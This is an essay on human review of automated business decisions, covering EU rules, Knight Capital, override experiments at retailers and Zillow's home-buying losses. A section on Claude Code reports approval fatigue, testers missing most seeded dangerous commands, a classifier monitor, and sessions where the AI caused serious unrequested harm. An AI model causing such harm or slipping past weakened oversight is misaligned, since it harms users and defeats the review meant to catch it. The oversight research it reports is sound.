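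Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

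None of this requires human approval before an action takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, a person only needs to be able to step in. Knight's senior staff could see the positions growing, but orders kept going out for about 45 minutes. A right to intervene is much more useful to someone overseeing loan applications than to someone watching a router trade $148 million a minute.

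Most pricing and supply software is also outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk uses. These are AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include a few business decisions.

| System | On the Annex III list? |
|---|---|
| Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | Yes |
| Assessing whether a person is creditworthy | Yes, except to detect fraud |
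| Giving workers tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits | Yes |
| Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Yes |
| Setting prices in a shop | No |
| Ordering stock for a warehouse | No |
| Choosing which business customer to call next | No |

The list is based on possible harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bad stock order can lose a company millions without harming any of these. The Act probably wouldn't cover Knight's router at all, because the definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. The market access rule makes no such distinction, which seems wiser for this kind of accident, since a fixed program can send a million wrong orders as easily as a language model can.

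The most recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the high-risk group further. AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only searches for the cheapest gas for a heating network would therefore not be a safety component, though it probably would be if a fault could leave hospitals without heating in winter.

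The amendment also postponed the rules. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore use an old credit-scoring system for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

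### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is older and already in force. It gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), explains that the article applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

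Such a decision is forbidden, whether or not the person objects, unless it is necessary for a contract with them, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human usually intervenes after the decision, so even here the law does not require approval beforehand.

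The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for its data on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

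If that argument had succeeded, OQ could hardly have used her rights against anyone. The bank would have been responsible for the decision but generally did not know how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have been responsible.

On 7 December 2023 the court closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Article 22 therefore applies to the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorises credit scores, and did not itself outlaw them.

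This matters for any platform whose recommendations people accept almost automatically. Suppose the hardware chain lets self-employed builders buy on credit. An outside company scores each applicant, and a clerk at the chain refuses nearly everyone who scores below 60. Even though the clerk clicks a button every time, under the SCHUFA ruling the score would probably count as the decision. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner said on the day of the ruling that companies often use AI systems, as they use credit agencies, to prepare decisions.

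The court did not set a percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and a score that is only one of several real considerations may not qualify. Its reasoning also depended on three parties being involved. If the chain calculated the score itself, the main question would be whether the clerk's review was genuine.

Article 22 covers decisions about people, so it does not apply to the hoses. An order for more hoses is not a decision about a person, and neither is a shelf price that is the same for everyone. A price calculated for one customer could be, but $2 off a hose would not affect anyone significantly. A personal price for something expensive and essential is a harder case.

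Article 22 may still change. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, objected that a Commission proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law is in force.

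### Should other industries have limits like these?

The first argument for extending finance-style limits is speed. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If it had disconnected the router after only five minutes, it would still have lost about $50 million. At that rate, no realistic improvement in human oversight is enough, so software has to block the orders.

Self-interest does not reliably lead companies to build such software. Knight's survival was at stake and it had already had a $7.5 million warning, yet it did not link its limits to its orders. Other people also bear some of the harm. The SEC wrote the market access rule partly to protect other firms and the financial system, and a similar argument could apply to automated orders that worsen a shortage for other buyers.

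The first argument against extending the limits is cost. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the compliance burden was heavier than expected, and because applying them before the technical standards were ready risked raising costs significantly. A small retailer could easily spend more on certificates than it would lose through wrong orders. Knight's experience also suggests that a legal duty can produce paperwork instead of protection. A year after the rule took effect, its staff were still adding systems to the written description of its controls, and none of that work identified the problem with the router.

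Most business errors also do harm much more slowly. The mistaken $19 price on the garden hose cost the hardware chain $189 in seven and a half hours. The same error on 10,000 products would have cost the chain $1.89 million, which Knight lost every 11 seconds on average. The chain has time to notice the error, restore its prices and cancel orders that the supplier has not yet delivered. Knight's trades were complete as soon as they happened, so it had to trade again to get rid of the shares.

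Business orders usually do harm slowly, which is a good reason not to copy the whole rule, but they can be harder to reverse than they seem. A buyer can't return 40 tonnes of lettuce a week later, and a supplier that has started cutting steel to a customer's measurements will expect payment even if the customer cancels.

The arguments on both sides support a fairly narrow legal duty to check automated actions, limited to systems whose losses build up faster than people can react or fall mainly on outsiders. A rule for every company that automates its inventory orders would be hard to justify from the case of one stockbroking firm, particularly since that firm was already subject to a rule requiring checks.

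A company can adopt the technical controls even if no law requires them. Suppose a fault makes the nightly job repeat the order for 200 hoses a hundred times. Each order costs $5,000, which is under the $10,000 cap, so all of them go through and the chain buys $500,000 of hoses. A daily limit of $20,000 on hose orders would stop the fifth order, and a check for duplicates would stop the second. Both are simple comparisons that take almost no computing power. The chain would need to link them to write-back and keep them out of the control of whoever runs the ordering software.

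## When people override automated stock and price recommendations

The earlier examples assumed that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong orders and spoils 5 per cent of sound ones. Companies can rarely check such figures against their own records, which show only the results of the option they chose. A few retailers have measured the effect of overrides by ignoring some of their employees' changes at random.

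### Overrides that lost money and overrides that made it

A US car-parts retailer used software to identify parts that sold too slowly to justify their shelf space. The software forecast demand for each part in each shop from data such as local car registrations, the weather and the part's history. The merchants who chose the shops' stock rejected more than half of the proposed removals. Two business professors, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, worked with the retailer to test whether the merchants were right, and published the results in 2020. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, randomly selected shops followed the software while others followed the merchants' overrides.

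The shops that followed the merchants made 5.77 per cent less profit, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Overrides raised profit by more than 23 per cent on parts that were new to the market, but lowered it on established and declining parts, which made up the vast majority. The merchants seem to have had useful information about a small share of the range, but they overrode recommendations across all of it.

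Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, ran two similar experiments on prices. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando blocked some of these overrides at random and compared the results. The first experiment covered only the less promising half of the overrides, which the software identified by comparing the profit margin it predicted at its own price with the margin it predicted at the manager's. The second covered the full range of overrides. The table shows what happened to products when Zalando blocked their overrides.

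| | Less promising half | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237 per cent is probably so large because the managers' discounts had left almost no profit. When Zalando blocked every override, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Blocking the more promising half reduced profit, so some of the managers' discounts were better than the software's.

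One weakness of the overrides was that managers chose a single discount for all countries. A manager who wanted to clear a dress that was selling badly in Finland would also cut its price in Spain, where it might have sold anyway. The experiments were short, though. Clothes that don't sell within two weeks may need an even bigger discount at the end of the season, and that loss would not appear in the results.

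Zalando has since tested newer pricing software for its sales campaigns. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 trials in twelve countries during 2023 and 2024, in which the software made 6 per cent more profit than manual pricing. Net sales rose by 2.23 per cent, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of 0.83 per cent to a rise of 5.33 per cent. The trials don't show whether managers could have improved the software's prices by changing a few of them.

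### Information that the software lacks

The car-parts merchants did well on new parts because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows how a new part is selling long before an independent retailer does. The professors learned in interviews that suppliers and merchants talked about these sales all the time. The software had no sales history for these parts and no access to the conversations.

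People may also need to override a recommendation because of a local event that isn't in the software's data. Suppose the water company announces that it will ban garden hoses around Riverside from next Monday. A hardware chain's software proposes ordering 60 more hoses for its Riverside store, based only on strong sales last May. The store's manager, who has heard about the ban on local radio, should reject the order.

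Convenience-store managers seem to use information that their ordering system lacks when they override it. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) studied a chain that gave some of its shops a simple system that recommended orders based on a moving average of past sales. Service levels in these shops rose by 2.9 per cent without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5 per cent less time on orders each day. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended, because they expected increases in demand that it had not yet detected. Li and colleagues think this discretion helped, but the experiment compared shops with and without the system, so it did not test the overrides separately.

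In a second experiment at a car-parts chain, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the demand forecast instead of the final decision. The software then calculated the stock from the changed forecast. This raised profit by 4.92 per cent compared with full automation, whereas overrides of the final decision had lowered it in the first experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but a plausible explanation is that merchants can have useful information about demand without knowing how to turn it into the right stock quantity. For example, a merchant who hears that a part is selling well still doesn't know how many each of several hundred shops should hold.

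Even changes to a forecast add noise. If e is the error in the software's forecast and a is the merchant's adjustment, the variance (the average squared spread) of the final error is

**var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2·cov(e, a)**

The covariance, cov(e, a), is negative when merchants tend to adjust in the opposite direction to the software's errors. Review reduces the variance only if cov(e, a) is below −½·var(a). If the software forecasts sales of 50 hoses and 60 are sold, a merchant who adds 15 to the forecast cuts the error from 10 to 5, but one who adds 25 raises it to 15, despite being right that the forecast was too low. An adjustment in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the software's error.

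The car-parts merchants passed this test. According to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but also removed 4,130 because they tended to go in the right direction. The net reduction of 1,769 was less than half of what the merchants' information contributed, because noise in their adjustments offset the rest.

More consistent pricing can be worth more than a salesperson's private information about the customer. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* modelled each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminium retailer and showed salespeople the prices their own models recommended. The models lacked the salespeople's private information, but the recommendations still raised profit because they made pricing more consistent.

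### Why managers reject sound advice

Reviewers can err by rejecting sound advice, which researchers call under-reliance, or by accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. Managers at the fashion chain Zara are a well-documented example of under-reliance on an older system that used a demand forecast to recommend price cuts during clearance sales.

A 2008 pilot of Zara's system for recommending clearance prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent in two countries, and Zara then introduced the system elsewhere. Managers earned more when revenue rose, so the company expected them to follow its recommendations. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed only 61 per cent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 per cent in franchise countries. Managers often cut a price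 when the system recommended leaving it unchanged.

Before the system arrived, managers cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. Their screens still displayed the remaining stock prominently, and unsold clothes look like failure. For each additional week the stock was likely to last, managers became about 0.9 percentage points more likely to reject the recommended price. But selling everything can earn less. A store that sells 70 of 100 shirts at €20 takes €1,400, while one that cuts the price to €13 and sells all 100 takes €1,300.

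With each additional price to set in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to deviate from the system's recommendations, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to. Under a heavier workload, managers seem to have fallen back on the old rule in Zara's own stores and let the system decide in franchises.

Zara tried two changes to the screen. In 2011 it began showing each manager a revenue score, which compared clearance revenue with what the initial stock would have brought in at full price, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week a year earlier, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points. Managers probably found the score hard to interpret without an earlier one to compare it with.

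Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use managers of company-owned stores as a comparison group. The increase was largest, at 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the system least. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. Revenue scores also improved between 2010 and 2013, but following more recommendations is useful only if the recommendations are good.

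People can also reject sound advice out of fear. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Alibaba's human buyers, who could ignore the software's recommendations, with software whose orders were final. The software ran out of stock less often and held less stock. During Covid-19 lockdowns, the human buyers panicked and ordered too much.

During the lockdowns, larger orders did not prevent empty shelves. In Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of an order twice the normal size that takes 30 per cent longer to arrive and comes 20 per cent short. If a buyer ordered 400 units instead of the usual 200, and delivery normally took 10 days, the order would take 13 days and bring only 320 units. The shelf could be empty for three extra days and then hold 120 units too many. The software did better because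 it had learned how suppliers respond to large orders.

The trial on Alibaba's Tmall site ran from August 2020 to November 2021, and by then software was ordering more than half of the products. Xin and colleagues estimated that for goods with daily sales of $10 million, the best version could add $31 million a year to profit. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba. At that time the software worked best for slow sellers such as toilet brushes, while people still ordered fast sellers and goods with frequent promotions. Xie and colleagues explain that the early software also needed separate models for different groups of products. Its successor uses one model for the whole range, including fast sellers. A company should therefore retest how it divides work between people and software when the software changes.

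Managers sometimes reject advice because the system ignores a cost they bear. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* studied 19,417 combinations of items and supermarkets and found that managers consistently changed the timing of automated orders. A manager who must find staff to unpack a Saturday delivery may have good reason to move it to Thursday. If many managers make the same change, the company should make the software account for the cost instead of urging them to comply.

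Incentives can also make overrides worse. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* warns that colleagues with competing interests can undermine a manager's judgement. For example, a sales director whose bonus falls when a product runs out will press the planner to order more of it, regardless of demand.

### One habit that causes both errors

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand with a computer's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the computer's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information that the computer lacked. This habit can lead people to rely on the computer too little when they have no extra information and too much when they do.

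Suppose the software recommends 200 hoses and the buyer, who has 300 in mind, always settles halfway, at 250. The buyer has relied too much on the software and ordered too few if they wanted 300 because a rival shop is about to close, but has relied on it too little and ordered too many if 300 was only a hunch.

Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced both errors by telling people which inputs the computer used. A screen could show that the hose forecast includes past sales, the weather and current stock, but not the opening or closing of rival shops. The buyer then knows that the closure is a reason to deviate from the forecast, while a hot weekend is already included. This information is easy to add and more useful to a reviewer than a general assurance that the model is accurate.

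Under-reliance seems to be the more common problem where people used to make the decision themselves and have strong views about it, as at Zara and the car-parts retailer. Over-reliance is the greater risk when requests are frequent, look alike and are nearly always harmless. People may also be more willing to use software if they can override it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants delegated more pricing decisions when they could override the result.

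### Why people approve almost everything

The largest recent measurements of over-reliance come from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Earlier in 2026, Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quoted Anthropic's figure that users approved 93 per cent of requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

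As with planners who accept nearly every recommendation, this could mean that most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Users usually have an opinion about a plan because it describes a whole piece of work, and it is much harder to form one about a single command late in a long series.

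Many users also switched off some permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission requests at all.

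To find out how many errors people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a language model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects would be. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making the automatic check the default.

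With these figures, the review rule gives a very different answer. Suppose again that 2 per cent of orders are wrong, a review costs $8 and spoiling a sound order costs $400. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests, so they can't wrongly reject much more than 3 per cent of the sound ones. With f at 3 per cent, the table shows how much money a wrong order must lose for a review to pay for itself.

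| Share of errors caught | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 60% (assumed earlier) | $1,650 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $5,800 |
| 13.6% (average) | $7,300 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | $19,800 |

Planners who review stock orders may do better or worse than these testers. But if their attention fades in the same way, a review step that is worthwhile at nine in the morning could lose money by eleven.

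Adding a person after the automatic check would not help much either. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, again about 5 per cent. The check would already have removed most errors, so a wrong order would have to cost about $170,000 before this second review paid for itself.

Anthropic examined real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

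### Choosing what people review

If reviewers' attention is limited, a company should direct it to the products where review helps most. In the second car-parts experiment, merchants changed about four in five forecasts for established products, but most of the benefit came from a few of those changes. Kesavan and colleagues divided the 17,476 products into ten groups by their gross margin in the previous year and estimated the benefit of review in each group.

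| Products reviewed | Share of the gain from reviewing everything |
|---|---|
| Top 10% by margin | 66% |
| Top 20% | 97% |
| Top 30% | 107% |
| All | 100% |

Reviewing the top 30 per cent earned more than reviewing everything because the merchants' changes to some low-margin products lost money. A company can rank its products this way in advance, although the best cut-off may differ the next year. It should also review new products, whatever their past margin, because merchants had the most to contribute there. Only 521 of the products in the experiment were new.

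This experiment also measured the net effect of two parts of the review rule, the losses that reviewers prevent and the sound decisions they spoil. If the average gain of 4.92 per cent applied to a product that earns $5,000 a year, review would add $246. Weekly reviews at $8 each would cost $416 a year. A product would need to earn about $8,500 a year to justify them, so it makes sense to review products that earn less than that less often or not at all.

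When a check in Claude Code's automatic mode blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. A user who sees only a few requests is more likely to read them, but will never see the dangerous commands that the check lets through. The company should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of actions that passed.

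Overrides need checking too. At Zalando, a second group of managers approved the price changes, but in batches that could contain thousands of products. They looked only at the overall level of discount, so they were unlikely to notice one bad price. Huelden and colleagues propose using the predicted margins to block the worst overrides and let the better ones through. This worked in their first experiment, but the software that makes the predictions lacks the manager's information, so it may block the override for the Riverside hosepipe ban. It would be safer to send a blocked override back to the manager and ask for evidence.

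Many systems ask for a reason only when someone rejects a recommendation. This could increase over-reliance, though none of these field experiments tested that requirement on its own. A manager in a hurry can also type "local knowledge" every time. A company could also ask for reasons for a few randomly chosen approvals, and it could ask for a numerical forecast instead of a general explanation, such as "Riverside will sell 80 per cent fewer hoses from Monday", which somebody can check a month later.

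The number can also go straight into the forecast, as in the second car-parts experiment. This may reduce under-reliance too. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested product recommendations for vending machines. Workers were reluctant to follow the recommendations but became more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts.

### Measuring whether review works

Seeding known errors, as Anthropic did, is the most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The hardware chain could put 50 false orders into its approval queue over three months, with wrong stock counts, units and prices, and make sure that none can reach a supplier. If the reviewers catch 30, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 46 to 73 per cent. Spreading the false orders across the day would show whether attention fades. The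 chain should also include subtle errors, because a reviewer who catches an order for 20,000 hoses may still approve one for 362.

Reviewers can spoil sound orders, and seeded errors do not show how often this happens. For forecasts, the company can check by comparing the software's figure and the reviewer's figure with actual sales. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets made this comparison for about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments usually improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually helped. A company could therefore start by requiring reviewers to give evidence when they raise a forecast.

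More accurate forecasts do not always bring more profit, as the second car-parts experiment confirmed. A forecast error of 20 units matters little for a cheap part that keeps for years, but it matters a lot for lettuce, which spoils quickly. Price recommendations that a manager rejects can't be checked against actual results, because the company never charged those prices.

To measure how overrides affect profit, the company has to ignore some of them at random. The hardware chain could ignore one override in ten and compare profits on those products with profits on the products where it followed the manager. It should exempt changes made for safety or legal reasons, and track results until the end of the season so that leftover stock is counted. Managers will dislike being overruled, so the chain should tell them about the test in advance and show them the results, including the kinds of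 product on which they did better than the software.

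## Zillow's automated home buying

In 2021 the US property website Zillow lost $881 million in the division that bought homes at prices set largely by software, repaired them and resold them. According to former staff, managers raised the software's prices across the country at once, and the company bought thousands of homes before it knew what they would sell for. The car-parts and fashion retailers, by contrast, could test overrides on a limited number of products and see the results within weeks or months.

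The service, Zillow Offers, began in 2018 and promised owners a quick sale without viewings. Zillow aimed to break even on the homes, within 2 per cent either way, and earn money mainly from fees. This required forecasting a home's price three to six months ahead, as Zillow (2021) explained on its November earnings call. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the goal was to become a "market maker" and not a "market risk taker".

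### One offer, from estimate to resale

The process started with the Zestimate, the free computer estimate of a home's value that Zillow publishes on its website. The table shows the usual steps for a hypothetical home.

| Step | Price | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The Zestimate model values the home | $410,000 | Nobody yet |
| A pricing analyst compares it with recent sales nearby | $400,000 | The analyst, who sees that it faces a busy road |
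| Other models forecast what it will sell for after repairs | $408,000 | Staff who can adjust the forecast |
| An inspector visits and lists the repairs | $400,000 | The inspector, who finds $8,000 of work |
| Zillow makes its final offer | $400,000 | The owner, who can refuse, and Zillow until it signs |
| Zillow buys, repairs and lists the home | Not yet known | Zillow, but it can change only the repairs and the asking price |

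The owner could choose a closing date up to 90 days away. After closing, Zillow could undo a purchase only by finding another buyer.

Zillow made the first steps more automatic in February 2021, when it began inviting the owners of more than 500,000 homes to sell for their Zestimate, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021). An inspector still checked each home's details before Zillow paid.

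### The push for volume

Zillow and its former staff agree that the company wanted to buy more homes in 2021, but they give different accounts of what it did to the prices.

In early 2021 house prices were rising faster than Zillow's models predicted, so its offers were low. It made more money per home than planned but bought only 1,856 homes in the first quarter. "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace," the finance chief, Allen Parker, later told analysts, as The Real Deal (2021) reported. Parker conceded that the forecasts had not been keeping up with prices. Purchases rose to 3,805 in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when Zillow sold only 3,032 homes, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its inventory grew from $491 million in December 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*.

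Former staff told reporters about an initiative called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor, a larger rival. Under the project, Zillow reportedly added up to 7 per cent to the price set by the software and analysts. Zillow's *Appendix* (2026), which reprints rulings from an investor lawsuit, includes a court's summary of this allegation. One former analyst quoted by the investors priced a home at $800,000 and then saw the system add $75,000. The analyst could edit other values in the pricing spreadsheet, but not that one. Because the add-on came after the analyst's review, the review no longer controlled the final price. Analysts who complained were told that the system was working as intended.

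Zillow does not appear to dispute that it adjusted prices, but it disputes why. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes manual adjustments to the algorithms "to improve their accuracy". No court has decided who is right. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

Repairs also became a problem. Former staff said that Zillow cut contractors' rates and that some contractors then turned down its work. When Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts on 18 October, it blamed a shortage of labour and supplies.

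On 2 November Zillow closed the business. In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it expected to sell them for less than they had cost. It also announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce, which *Zillow to kill its iBuying program* (Blake, 2021) estimated at roughly 1,605 jobs.

In November, Zillow expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Homes resold for more than it expected, and Zillow (2022) reported a write-down of only $93 million, for a total of about $405 million over the two quarters. Later accounts that put the total at more than $500 million are based on the November forecast. The division's $881 million loss for the year is larger because it also includes costs such as paying staff, selling homes and closing the business.

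### Why a model that is right on average can lose money

Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $400,000. Its model is right on average, but half the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. The owners know what their homes are worth and sell only if the offer is higher. Zillow then buys only the 50 homes on which it bid $420,000. It loses $20,000 on each, or $1 million in total, before fees and costs.

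Soon after Zillow closed its automated home-buying business, Mind Matters (2021) argued that owners know things a model may not, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, and can ask a local estate agent for a second opinion.

The example is extreme because real owners are also unsure of the value, and many will accept less for a quick sale. Let k be the amount below the home's value that an owner would accept, after allowing for Zillow's fee. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, then

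**average overpayment on homes bought = σ · φ(k/σ) / Φ(k/σ)**

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table uses a σ of $20,000.

| k | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| −$20,000 (the fee outweighs the convenience) | 16% | $30,500 |
| $0 | 50% | $16,000 |
| $20,000 | 84% | $5,800 |

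The loss is small when owners badly want a quick sale and grows as they become choosier. A fee recovers some of it, and a more accurate model reduces it because owners receive fewer overly generous offers.

Raising every offer brings in more sellers but increases the total loss. In the first example, adding $25,000 to all 100 offers would make half of them $45,000 too high and the other half $5,000 too high. Zillow would buy all 100 homes instead of 50, losing an average of $25,000 on each, and its total loss would rise from $1 million to $2.5 million.

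### Why testing on past sales misses this

Barton told investors that Zillow had tested its forecasts with historical data and countless simulations. Such a backtest compares the model's prices with actual sale prices. In the example, it would find errors of $20,000 in both directions and an average error of zero. That average is correct for all homes, but Zillow's offers affect which homes it buys, and records of past sales to other buyers don't show who would have accepted those offers.

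Shadow mode would not help either, because no owner can accept an offer that Zillow only records.

Even a check based on real offers can mislead a company if it covers only the offers that owners rejected. In February 2021 Zillow's chief analytics officer said on television that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, the prices were within 1 per cent of its offers. Zillow could pass this test and still overpay for the homes it bought. Suppose that 10 per cent of owners accept and Zillow overpays them by an average of $30,000. If its offers are right on average, those to the other 90 per cent are about $3,300 too low, which is 0.8 per cent of the price of a $400,000 home.

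Zillow would have needed a limited trial with real money to find the problem. It could have bought 100 homes, resold them promptly, and waited for the results before buying more. Even if the profit or loss per home had a standard deviation of $40,000, the average would be accurate to within about $8,000, which is enough to detect an average loss of $20,000. Zillow could also have randomly set some offers 3 per cent above the model's price and others 3 per cent below, to measure how higher offers changed the number of sellers and the loss on each home.

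The trial would need a comparison group because a rising market can hide overpayment. If Zillow pays $20,000 too much for a home that gains $32,000 before resale, it still appears to have made $12,000. Zillow had bought and resold thousands of homes by early 2021, but its profits in a rising market were little evidence of how well it had priced them. Homes whose owners refused Zillow's offers would make a good comparison because public records later show what many of them sold for. If those homes sold for more relative to the model's forecast than the homes Zillow bought in the same area and month, selective acceptance is a likely reason.

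### Months between a purchase and the evidence

Zillow bought about 105 homes a day in the third quarter. If it took 90 days to buy, repair and resell a home, Zillow would have bought nearly 9,500 more before it saw what the first one sold for. Overpaying by $20,000 on each of those would have cost about $190 million.

The earliest results are also likely to be too favourable. A home Zillow bought cheaply can sell within days, while one it overpaid for may sit on the market until Zillow cuts the price. The average resale result looks good at first and gets worse as the slower homes sell. The former analyst who saw the $75,000 add-on also reviewed homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and blamed the add-ons every time. Zillow judged analysts partly on the accuracy of their prices, so this analyst had a reason to blame something other than their own pricing, but unsold homes were the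 right ones to check for overpayment.

The repair backlog lengthened the delay and added holding costs, which an employee told reporters were about $225 a day per home. At that rate, holding a home for another 90 days would cost about $20,000, as much as the overpayment in the example.

Zillow could not immediately stop buying homes after it decided to close the business. When it announced the closure, it owned about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract, according to RISMedia (2021). It took ownership of 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter, although it had stopped signing new contracts in October.

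### Checks that would have limited the loss

The share of owners who accepted Zillow's offers would have been the fastest warning, because Zillow learns it within days, without having to resell any homes. An employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50 to 60 per cent. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee added (reprinted in Inman, 2021). Barton, however, put the share at about 10 per cent of serious sellers. The two figures may cover different places, months or stages of the process. A company that uses this check has to define the acceptance rate first, and then its software can stop new offers in any city where the rate jumps above the target.

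A cap on inventory would have limited Zillow's losses even if nobody had noticed a warning. The cap would need to include homes under contract, since Zillow had almost as many of those as it owned. If Zillow had been capped at 5,000 homes in total, instead of the 18,000 it reached, and the write-downs had fallen in proportion, they would have been about $113 million instead of $405 million.

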